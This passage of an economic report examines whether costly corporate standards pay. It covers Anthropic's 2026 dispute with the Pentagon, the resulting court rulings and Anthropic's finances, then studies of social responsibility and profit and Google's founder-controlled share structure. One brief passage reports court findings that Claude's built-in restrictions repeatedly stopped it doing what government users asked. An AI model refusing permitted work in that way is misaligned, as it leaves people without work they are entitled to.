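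Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

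OpenAI's deal shows a limit to what one company's refusal can achieve. Hart and Zingales's Walmart example assumes that customers can't buy the magazines next door. If another supplier accepts the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal may prevent little of the harm it was worried about, though it did draw attention to the issue.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Friedman made a similar complaint, but he made an exception for companies with a purpose other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its investors knew it had such a purpose. A supplier that declines some work also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon promptly did.

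### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in March 2026. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, finding that the key facts were not in dispute. She held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before imposing the measures.

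Judge Lin's strongest evidence was the government's behaviour. Its whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the memo's author emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in sensitive work. Judge Lin thought this made no sense if they really feared sabotage.

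The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the other case. In April it declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

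Different statutes explain part of the disagreement. The one in Judge Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The one in the Washington case is much broader, because it refers to "any person" and includes manipulating how a product works.

The judges also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noting that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also referred to a dispute over whether Anthropic's rules barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. In Judge Lin's account, this amounted to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made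 to a software supplier, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Both cases may continue. Huamani reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling. It had already appealed against the March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

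Even under Judge Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can choose another AI supplier. The law may protect a company from punishment for holding to a costly standard, but the company has no right to keep the customer.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had lost only that money, its refusal would have cost about as little as Google's did in 2018.

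The supply-chain risk designation threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut this estimate. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

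Judge Lin's order in March prevented most of this damage, at least for a time, but it did not bring back the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said in June it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider, which implies that Anthropic had a very strong position there. Anthropic therefore lost both the contract and the chance to grow with a large customer. The ruling in September also lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' military work, though it does not revive Hegseth's ban on all other dealings with Anthropic.

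We can put the threat into a simple calculation. Let V be the income from the contract, R the further income that a punishment would take away, and p the probability of being punished. Refusing pays for itself only if it earns at least

V + p × R.

Before 2026, a technology company would have assumed almost no chance of government retaliation, so refusing a contract worth $100 million a year would have cost it $100 million. If the chance of retaliation is one half and the resulting loss is $3 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises to $1.6 billion. Both numbers are guesses, but the expected loss from retaliation would exceed the value of the contract under any plausible assumptions.

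Google made its decision after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Google had far more income at risk than Anthropic did, and the Justice Department was still pursuing it in two antitrust cases. Its agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a change in values than it would have been a year earlier. But Google had dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025, a year before the government threatened anyone.

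### What refusal earned

Anthropic's gains are much harder to measure. Its revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, just after the dispute, and by another 47 per cent in the third. If the publicity accounted for only 1 per cent of revenue in those six months, it brought in $286 million, more than the Pentagon agreement could have paid over two years. Offsetting a loss of $3 billion would have required about 10 per cent.

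Only the first of these is easy to believe. Anthropic's refusal was just as well known in the third quarter as in the second, yet growth fell by two thirds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when the company's models compared poorly with its competitors'. Anthropic also reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Customers seem to choose an AI model mainly for its capability and price.

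The evidence on staff is a little better. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic wants to hire people like these, and by Frank's reasoning they should be easier to recruit if they admire the company. But signing a brief doesn't show that they would change jobs. Anthropic's employees also own shares that may soon be worth a great deal, so, as with Google's recruits in 2004, it is hard to separate the appeal of the company's standards from the appeal of its shares.

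Investors do not seem to have minded. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute, but Judge Lin replied that the increase reflected her order suspending the measures. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion of it.

### Whether Anthropic makes money

Accounts of Anthropic's finances differ widely, mainly because they use different measures of profit. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share offering, and on 2 November it added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the figures for the second and third quarters. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, which researches the social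 effects of AI, gives the nine-month totals. Subtracting the second and third quarters from those totals gives the first quarter.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating income ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | about 4.7 | about −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | −1.3 |

The revenue figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.

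Anthropic has roughly broken even on operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business. It attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts that spending at $5 billion. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion expense for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

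Anthropic prefers an adjusted profit margin that leaves out share-based pay and the charitable charges. On that measure, its margin was 15 per cent in the third quarter, down from 19 per cent in the second. This overstates its profitability, because share-based pay is a cost to shareholders: each new share reduces their part of the company. Mowshowitz quotes a margin of 11 per cent and revenue of $16.8 billion, but he wrote before Anthropic published its results.

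Mowshowitz reports that cash flow, the money coming in minus the money going out, was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while the table implies an operating loss of about $0.7 billion. Both can be right because paying staff in shares is an expense that uses no cash, and a company that collects money from customers in advance receives the cash before it can count it as revenue.

Net income looks far worse. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, and Mowshowitz discusses an earlier loss of about $80 billion. Most of these losses come from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 and can exchange the loan for shares worth $100 at the time of the loan. If the shares rise to $300, the company owes something worth $300, so its accounts show a loss of $200. No cash has left the company,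 and the loss arose only because investors think the business is worth more.

Operating income and cash matter most in judging whether Anthropic can afford its standards. The company is close to breaking even and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It could survive without its Pentagon work for a very long time.

### Differences between the two companies

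Alphabet is far more profitable than Anthropic, yet Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and Google accepted them. Market power gives a company more freedom to keep costly standards, as Roe argued, but it does not explain this result. Anthropic was spending money from investors who expect large profits later. Such funding gives a young company some of the same freedom for as long as investors are willing to provide it.

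Google and Anthropic differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show which kind of company keeps its standards. Google is more than twenty years older and sells hundreds of products, so a government would have many ways to punish it. Anthropic sells essentially one product, and its reputation for safety is a larger part of what it offers customers and recruits. Anthropic also wrote its two restrictions recently, and its founders still run the company, whereas Google's founders had given up their executive posts years before it dropped its list. It might be fairer to compare Anthropic with Google in 2010, when Google was twelve years old and left China.

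Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies, despite their different legal structures, all resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest". The Pentagon dispute is a substantial exception, because Anthropic refused after Hegseth had told it what the punishment would be. It might have expected to win in court or gain customers, but few advisers concerned only with shareholder value would have recommended the risk. Still, one exception does not refute her general claim. Mowshowitz, who is more sympathetic to Anthropic, thinks its prospectus plays down the company's "willingness to pay real costs for safety". As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic would slow the development of the most advanced AI only if the whole industry did the same.

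Anthropic may also find it harder to refuse work in the future. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It can pay those bills only by growing much more. Google declared its code yellow over a single weak quarter, even though it had no debts to suppliers close to this size.

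## What studies of many companies show

The examples of Google and Anthropic are not enough to show whether high standards usually help or hurt profits. Researchers have tried to find out by studying hundreds or thousands of companies. Most of these studies measure "corporate social responsibility", a broad term that also covers things like charitable giving and good working conditions, which this report does not count as standards.

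Studying more companies does not necessarily give a better answer. If responsible companies are more profitable, this may be because profitable companies can afford to be responsible, or because good managers tend to produce both profit and responsibility. Companies that fail because of their standards also drop out of the data.

This last problem can make a costly standard look profitable. Suppose four companies would earn $2 million, $4 million, $10 million and $20 million a year without a standard, an average of $9 million. They all adopt one that costs each of them $5 million a year and earns nothing back. The two weakest start losing money and close. The other two now earn $5 million and $15 million, an average of $10 million. A researcher who compared these two survivors with four similar companies without the standard would find that the companies with it earned more on average, even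 though it reduced the profit of every company that adopted it.

### The average link is small

Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does it pay to be good...and does it matter?*, combined the results of 251 studies of social responsibility and financial performance. Giving more weight to larger studies, they found an average correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The link was weaker in the 106 studies from the most recent decade.

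A correlation of 0.11 means that differences in responsibility account for about 1 per cent of the differences in financial performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a company in the more responsible half has about a 53.5 per cent chance of being in the more profitable half, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link. This link is too weak to recommend responsibility as a way to increase profits, but it suggests that responsible companies do not generally perform poorly, at least among those that survive.

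An earlier review, *Corporate social and financial performance* by Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), concluded more optimistically that corporate virtue was likely to pay off. It found a stronger link with financial performance when researchers measured responsibility by a company's reputation. This is a reason for caution, since people may think well of a company partly because it is successful.

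More recent reviews reach a different conclusion. *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance and firm* (2026) combined 82 studies and found a positive link, with no sign that journals had favoured positive results. It also found that responsible conduct tended to come before better financial performance rather than after it, which counts against the idea that companies become responsible once they are rich. Good management could still be the cause of both, since a new chief executive might improve working conditions one year and profits the next.

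By contrast, *How Does ESG Performance Affect Earnings?* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish striking results. It combined 44 studies of companies in the United States and Europe that compared environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings with return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns. A bachelor's thesis carries less authority than a journal article, but this one is closer to our question because it covers only accounting profit in rich countries.

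Studies disagree partly because they use different methods. *CSR and firm profitability* (2023), another review of earlier studies, found that the strength of the link depends on the statistical technique and on whether researchers account for company size. The link was also stronger for companies in industrial sectors, and stronger in China than in the United States.

### Comparing a company with others or with its own past

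In *Evidence on Social and Financial Performance*, Berchicci and King (2020) examined how much a researcher's choices can affect the answer. They started with six influential articles from one journal. The articles had reached conflicting conclusions, and all six used ratings from Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD), a research firm that scored companies on their treatment of employees, their products, their effect on the environment and similar matters.

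The six articles differed in how they weighted the ratings, how they measured financial performance and which other factors they allowed for. Berchicci and King combined these choices into 3,200 statistical models and ran them all on the same 2,024 companies. When they measured performance by return on assets, 50 per cent of the models found a statistically significant positive link between responsibility and performance, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and 3 per cent found a significant negative one. When they used the ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its assets, the figures were 47 and 12 per cent.

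The weighting of the ratings made little difference, but it mattered much more whether a model compared companies with one another or compared each company with itself in other years. When Berchicci and King used only changes within companies, most estimates were negative but not statistically significant. About 6 per cent were significantly negative, and fewer than 1 per cent were positive, none of them significantly.

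Two invented companies show how both results can come from the same data.

| | Responsibility rating | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, year 1 | 2 | 6.0% |
| Company A, year 2 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Company B, year 1 | 6 | 10.0% |
| Company B, year 2 | 7 | 9.8% |

Each company's profit fell when its responsibility rating rose. But Company B had a higher rating and a higher profit than Company A in both years, so comparing the two companies suggests that each extra point of responsibility goes with an extra percentage point of profit. Company B might be more profitable because it has better managers or is in a better industry.

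Comparing a company with its own past removes such lasting differences, which is a good reason to take the negative results seriously. But a new standard may cost money at once and take years to earn people's trust, so comparing one year with the next can miss the benefit. This method also can't measure the effect of a standard that stays the same. Google has always refused to sell places in its unpaid search results, for example, so we cannot compare its profits with and without that policy.

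### Votes that narrowly passed or failed

Caroline Flammer's *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015) uses shareholder votes to approximate the ideal experiment, in which researchers would choose companies at random and make them adopt higher standards. Shareholders of US companies can propose resolutions on social or environmental issues. A company where 51 per cent of votes favour a proposal is probably much like one where 49 per cent do, so a difference in their later performance may be due to the proposal passing.

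Flammer used shareholder votes from 1997 to 2012. On the day of the vote, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed did 0.92 per cent better than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. The companies that adopted proposals also had better accounting results afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because good managers or high profits should be about equally common just above and just below the 50 per cent line.

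Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of ESG on financial performance*, repeated the analysis with votes from 2006 to 2018. The gain on the day of the vote was slightly larger, at 1.22 per cent, but they found no improvement in companies' performance one to four years later. They suggest that passing a proposal may be largely symbolic. Shareholder proposals are not binding, so a company can lose the vote and change very little.

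Investors may have been too optimistic on the day, or the benefits may have been too small to detect. Only 177 of the 2,586 social and environmental proposals in the sample came within ten percentage points of the pass mark. With so few close votes, the study could easily have missed a modest change in profit.

The outcomes of close votes may also not be random. Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, found that managers win far more of them than chance would predict. If managers can usually find the last few votes to defeat a proposal they dislike, the proposals that narrowly pass will often be ones that managers didn't mind, or ones at companies whose managers have little influence. Either difference could affect later profits. Bach and Metzger warn against using this method routinely. They studied shareholder proposals in general, so the problem may be larger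 or smaller for those on social issues.

Cao, Liang and Zhan (2016), in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that competitors' shares do worse when a company narrowly adopts a social responsibility proposal than when it narrowly rejects one. The competitors of adopting companies also have higher responsibility scores the following year, especially if they face strong competition. Some of the benefit of a high standard may therefore come at rivals' expense, and it may shrink as they catch up. A gain for the first company to adopt a standard does not show what would happen if the whole industry adopted it.

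These votes also concern changes that shareholders proposed, often against managers' wishes. Google's founders wrote their own standards and kept enough votes to defeat any proposal they opposed, so Google could hardly have been one of the companies where management narrowly lost.

### Satisfied staff and share returns

In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?* (2011), Edmans studied companies on the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" list. The list's compilers randomly select 250 workers at each company and ask them 57 questions on topics such as fairness, respect and pride in their work. From 1984 to 2009, the listed companies' shares returned 3.5 per cent a year more than expected given the overall market and other common influences on share prices. They returned 2.1 per cent a year more than shares of other companies in their industries, so much of their advantage came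 from being in industries that did well.

Even 2.1 per cent a year is a lot. If the rest of the industry returned 10 per cent a year, someone who invested in the listed companies would have about 60 per cent more money after 25 years than someone who invested in the rest.

Edmans used share returns to help separate cause from effect. He explains in *Employee satisfaction and firm value* that if high profits were making employees happy, the share price should already reflect those profits, so there would be no reason to expect unusually high returns later. He also found that companies on the list beat earnings expectations more often, as we would expect if investors had underestimated the value of satisfied staff.

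Investors who read his study could have bought these companies' shares and pushed up the price until the advantage disappeared. Advisor Perspectives' *The Best Companies to Work For are Also Good Investments* (2022) describes a later study by Hamid Boustanifar and Young Dae Kang, which extended the data to 2020, covered 283 listed companies, and still found high returns. Institutional Investor's *Want to Pick the Best Stocks?* reports that the returns were even better during crises.

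Results for social responsibility as a whole are less encouraging. Michael Porter, Mark Kramer and George Serafeim have usually been enthusiastic about the business case for responsibility, but Berchicci and King report that in 2019 the three argued that no study had found credible evidence linking it to unusually high share returns. Treating staff well may be more profitable than other kinds of responsibility, or investors may just be slower to notice its benefits.

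### Why share returns can mislead

Share returns and profits measure different things. A return depends on how much a company earns compared with what investors paid for its shares, so a company with ordinary profits can give its shareholders a high return if its shares were cheap. For example, if a company pays out all its profit every year, and its profit and share price stay the same, a shareholder's yearly return is the profit per share divided by the price paid per share.

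| Company | Yearly profit per share | Share price | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | $10 | $100 | 10% |
| High standards raise profit, but investors don't notice | $12 | $100 | 12% |
| High standards raise profit, and investors notice | $12 | $120 | 10% |
| Many investors refuse to own it | $10 | $80 | 12.5% |
| Many investors like its mission | $10 | $125 | 8% |

High standards raise profit by the same amount in the second and third rows, but shareholders get unusually high returns only if investors don't notice at first. A study that finds ordinary returns for responsible companies therefore doesn't prove that their standards add nothing to profit.

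The fourth row could be a tobacco company. The business earns no more than an ordinary company, but its shareholders do well because other investors' moral objections made the shares cheap. High returns on such shares would therefore not show that selling tobacco is unusually profitable.

The last row describes a company whose investors accept a lower return because they like what it does. This helps the company, which can raise $1 billion by selling 8 million new shares, while the ordinary company would have to sell 10 million. A low return to investors can therefore be a sign that a company's mission has made it cheaper to raise money.

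Profits are a better guide than investors' returns to whether a company can afford its standards. The evidence that responsibility raises profits is weaker than Edmans's results might suggest.

### Whether a mission helps with recruitment

Edmans's list measures how employees feel about their work, and they may be happy because of good pay rather than high standards. We would also like to know whether a social mission attracts better recruits or lets a company pay them less.

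*Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* looks at companies that match their employees' donations to charity. In theory, matching can raise money for charity without reducing profits if employees who care about good causes are more productive or like working with one another. The study found that companies with matching schemes had higher output per worker and were more likely to be on the list of best employers, and that this was not simply because technology companies are productive and tend to have such schemes.

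But productive companies can also afford to match donations, as Anthropic does. And matching donations doesn't stop a company from doing anything profitable, so people attracted by the matching may not care whether their employer turns down a lucrative contract.

Xu and colleagues cite a survey in which students said they would be more willing to pursue jobs at companies with better responsibility rankings. They also cite research finding that people who work for socially responsible companies are more committed to their jobs. Neither result shows how much pay anyone would give up, and students asked about responsibility may give the answer that makes them look good.

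An employer can test this more directly by advertising the same job in several versions, randomly varying the wage and whether the advertisement mentions a social mission. Suppose that without the mission, 100 people apply at $25 an hour and 120 at $30, while with it, 120 apply at $25. Mentioning the mission would then attract as many extra applicants as raising the wage by $5 an hour. The employer would still have to check how good those applicants were and how long they stayed. The experiment also measures the appeal of a mission when recruits don't have to give up anything to believe in it. It doesn't measure how staff react years later when the company breaks a promise, as Google's employees learned it was considering doing in China.

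### What happened when competition increased

Shleifer argued that competition can force companies to lower their standards, while Dewatripont and Tirole thought it usually would not. Comparing competitive industries with others does not show who is right, because managers who care about responsibility may choose industries where they face less pressure. Flammer's other study, *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015), partly avoids this problem by examining what happened after the US government cut tariffs.

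Flammer identified 34 unusually large cuts in import tariffs on manufactured goods since 1992. She matched each of 254 US companies in the affected industries with a similar company in an industry without a large cut. She then compared how their KLD ratings changed from the three years before the cuts to the three years after. This accounts for ratings rising almost everywhere.

The companies facing more foreign competition became more responsible. Before the cuts they had an average of 1.75 "strengths", KLD's term for practices it considers good. Afterwards they gained 0.3 to 0.4 more than the matched companies did, an increase of 18 to 23 per cent. Larger tariff cuts had larger effects. The result was similar when Flammer used only cuts from large international trade agreements, which a single industry would find hard to influence.

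Companies were selective about whom they helped:

| Group that benefited | Extra strengths after the tariff cut |
|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 |
| Customers | 0.134 |
| Environment | 0.057 |
| Society at large | 0.001 |

Most of the increase was for people the companies needed in order to compete. Companies that sold to the public responded more than twice as strongly as those that sold to other businesses, though Flammer cautions that the former may have faced tougher foreign rivals.

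This fits the idea that competition encourages standards that pay for themselves, but gives much less support to the idea that it will make companies protect people who are neither customers nor employees. Flammer also acknowledges that she did not measure whether the new practices raised profits. She thinks companies under pressure are unlikely to waste money on them, which is plausible but assumes part of what we want to know.

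The increase in competition was also fairly modest. The average tariff fell from 2.6 per cent to 1.3 per cent, about as much as under the 1989 trade agreement between the United States and Canada. Managers noticed, since companies in the affected industries became 38 per cent more likely to discuss increased competition in their annual reports, compared with 7 per cent for the others. But Shleifer had much fiercer competition in mind. Companies that closed quickly are also missing, because Flammer could include a company only if KLD still rated it at least a year after the tariff cut.

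### How well the findings apply to technology companies

Few of these studies would have included Google in its early years. KLD began with about 650 companies, mostly large US companies in the S&P 500. The list of best employers includes only companies with at least 1,000 employees. Flammer's tariff study covers manufacturers. Berchicci and King left out observations in which a company spent more on research than it earned in sales, which is reasonable for a statistical study but would exclude many young AI companies.

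The evidence on whether responsibility matters more or less in technology is mixed. Advisor Perspectives' *Employee Satisfaction Has Led to Higher Equity Prices* (2021) sets out the argument that satisfied staff are especially valuable in knowledge-based industries such as software. But Hull and Rothenberg (2008), in one of the six articles that Berchicci and King examined, found responsibility linked to better financial performance only in companies that spent little on research and development. Both could be right, because the first is about staff and the second about responsibility in general. Perhaps a company with a much better product has less need to stand out in other ways. Google's search engine might be an example.

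Responsibility ratings are also a doubtful measure of standards. Reinhardt and colleagues count only conduct that sacrifices profit, but KLD gives credit for a good practice whether it costs the company money or saves it. Childcare for employees and flexible working hours count as strengths. So does employee share ownership, which most technology companies offer for commercial reasons.

Refusals of income are much harder to see in such ratings. KLD's analysts rely mainly on public information, such as news reports, and match it to a fixed list of good and bad practices. They might hear about Google leaving China, but a search engine's decision not to charge websites for inclusion would not fit any of the usual categories well. Military contracts can only lower a company's score, so under that system Anthropic could have received the same mark for supplying the Pentagon whether or not it kept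 its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Berchicci and King found that different ways of combining KLD's scores gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The choice of formula therefore hardly matters, but all the formulas use the same ratings, so anything the ratings leave out would be missing from every result.

Ratings also combine standards that lower profit with ones that raise it, and companies presumably adopt the profitable ones first. Suppose a company has ten responsible practices, nine of which each raise its profit by $1 million a year. The tenth, refusing a contract, lowers it by $5 million. The ten practices add an average of $400,000 each, so a study would correctly find that responsible practices are profitable on average. The company would still make $5 million a year more if it took the contract.

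## What founder control does and does not protect

Page and Brin kept most of Google's votes partly to protect its principles, so Google's history is a good test of whether founder control protects a company's principles. They still held those votes when Google began charging merchants for inclusion in shopping results, linked browsing data to people's identities and dropped its promise not to build AI weapons. Outside shareholders could not have forced any of these decisions on them.

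### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

When Google went public in 2004, it sold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founders and other early shareholders kept Class B shares, which carry ten. Google told investors that Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, would have 37.6 per cent of the votes after the offering, and that executives and directors together would have 61.4 per cent.

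The founders expected their control to grow as shares changed hands. A Class B share, which has ten votes, becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it, so the founders' share of the vote rises as early investors sell. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founders own 30 Class B, early investors 50 Class B and the public 20 Class A. The founders have 300 of the 820 votes, or 37 per cent. If the early investors sell all their shares to the public and the founders buy none, the founders have 300 of 370 votes, or 81 per cent.

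Once only the founders hold ten-vote shares, the arithmetic is simple. If those shares make up a fraction f of the company and everyone else has one vote per share, the founders' share of the votes is

10f/(10f + 1 − f) = 10f/(1 + 9f).

This reaches one half when f is 1/11, so founders can control a company with about 9.1 per cent of its shares. If half of all the shares carry no votes, the formula becomes 10f/(0.5 + 9f), and founders need only about 4.5 per cent of the company's shares, all with ten votes each.

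| Ten-vote shares as a percentage of the company | Founders' votes if all other shares have one vote | Founders' votes if half of all shares have none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 29% |
| 5% | 34% | 53% |
| 10% | 53% | 71% |
| 20% | 71% | 87% |

### The non-voting shares

Founders' control shrinks when a company issues new voting shares to pay its staff or buy other companies. Founders who own 10 per cent of a company's shares have 53 per cent of the votes if their shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one. If the company then increases its total number of shares by a fifth by issuing one-vote shares to other people, the founders drop to 48 per cent of the votes and lose majority control. If the new shares carry no votes, the founders keep their 53 per cent.

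Page gave this reason in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, for creating a third class of shares. Every shareholder would receive one non-voting Class C share for each share they owned, and Google would then use Class C shares for staff pay and other purposes. Distributing the new shares would not change anyone's share of the votes. Page said the plan would affect control only "over the very long term" and was not particularly urgent.

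The founders could have sold all their new Class C shares and kept their Class B ones, halving their stake in the company without losing any votes. Google limited this with a "stapling" agreement, which required Page, Brin and Schmidt to give up one ten-vote Class B share for every Class C share they sold, until their holdings fell below a set level.

A committee of independent directors studied the plan for 15 months and recommended it. Shareholders then had to approve it, and Google said openly that it expected the plan to pass because the three men held a majority of the votes. Investors led by a Massachusetts pension fund sued in Delaware, arguing that the founders were getting lasting control without paying for it. Google settled in June 2013, shortly before the trial, and the founders kept the arrangement. Google agreed to compensate holders of the new shares if those shares traded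 too far below the voting shares in their first year, and in 2015 it paid out about $522 million.

The share structure has worked as Page and Brin intended. On 6 April 2026 Page had 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin 25.3 per cent, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Their Class B shares made up only about 6 per cent of Alphabet's shares. They also own Class C shares, and PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of a UN-backed investor network, puts their total stake at less than 12 per cent.

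Non-voting shares were 45 per cent of the total by then, and staff received all their share-based pay in them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, counts about 1.02 billion Class C shares that Alphabet has promised to staff or set aside for them. If those shares carried one vote each, issuing them all would reduce the founders' share of the votes from 52.7 to 49.2 per cent. Because they carry no votes, issuing them won't reduce the founders' share. The founders also lost little voting power when Alphabet sold new shares to the public in 2026. Class B shares had 58.9 per cent of the votes in April, and Alphabet (2026) told buyers they would have 58.83 per cent after the sale.

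The founders, Page and Brin, have only a narrow joint majority of the votes. They would lose it by selling a little over 9 per cent of their Class B shares, if the other Class B holders kept theirs. Neither founder has a majority alone. If Brin sold all his shares, Page would have about 36 per cent of the votes, enough to win most contests but not all.

### Why control might protect a mission

Google's founders wrote that dual-class shares would help the company meet its responsibility to the world. They also mentioned hostile takeovers in the media and technology industries. Hart and Zingales worried about bidders who would drop a costly standard after taking over a company. A founder with most of the votes can turn down such a bidder.

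Control also lets founders act on their principles while bearing only part of the cost. If Page and Brin own 12 per cent of Alphabet and adopt a standard that costs it $1 billion a year, they lose $120 million a year and other shareholders bear the rest. Friedman would call this spending other people's money. The founders could answer that they warned investors before they bought, since the 2004 letter said that new shareholders would have little ability to influence Google's strategy. But they would also bear only $120 million of the cost of a selfish decision, such as diverting $1 billion of the company's money to a project they enjoy.

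Founder control protects a mission only if the founders care about it and keep caring. They must also stay close enough to the business to notice when someone is about to abandon the mission, and they must face no other pressure as strong as the pressure from shareholders.

Google's founders cited three newspaper companies as models: the New York Times, the Washington Post and Dow Jones, which published the Wall Street Journal. Observers credited dual-class shares with letting these companies concentrate on serious news even when profits fluctuated. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, at first refused Rupert Murdoch's offer of roughly two thirds more than the market price, but in 2007 it sold the company to his News Corporation for about $5 billion. In 2013 the Washington Post's controlling family sold the newspaper to Jeff Bezos. Of the three, only the New York Times is still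 controlled by the same family. Extra votes let a family refuse an offer, but its members may eventually prefer the money or decide that a richer owner would look after the newspaper better.

### Google's record under its founders

Google's exit from China in 2010 is the best evidence that founder control mattered at the company. That year, The Wall Street Journal reported that Brin, who spent his early childhood in the Soviet Union, had pushed for Google to stop censoring its results. Chief executives who answer to ordinary shareholders would have found leaving harder to justify.

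Two years later Google broke its promise about shopping search. This time the founders must have been close enough to notice, because Page was chief executive. In his April 2012 letter he wrote that the founders had protected Google from "the temptation to sacrifice future opportunities to meet short-term demands". Within two months the company announced that it would charge merchants for inclusion in shopping search.

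Page's examples help explain how both could happen. He credited the founders' control with giving Google the independence to invest in Chrome and YouTube, and said that Google had worked on its Android phone software for over three years before the first handset went on sale, and for another three before the system became popular. He expected these investments to make money eventually. A founder can resist demands for quick profit and still drop a standard that he no longer thinks is worth its cost. Page may also have believed Google's explanation that paid listings would be more accurate, and so seen no conflict with his values.

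The code yellow of 2019 is harder to reconcile with founder control. Brin and Page had told investors in 2004 that a management team distracted by short-term targets was as pointless as a dieter who weighs himself every half hour. Fifteen years later they still had the votes to ignore a weak quarter, and Page was running Alphabet, yet managers took engineers off other work to rescue one. The pressure came from forecasts that executives had set and expected one another to meet, not from shareholders, who could not have removed anyone for missing the target. Founder control protected Brin and Page from shareholders, but managers several levels below them still had to answer to their bosses and work within their budgets.

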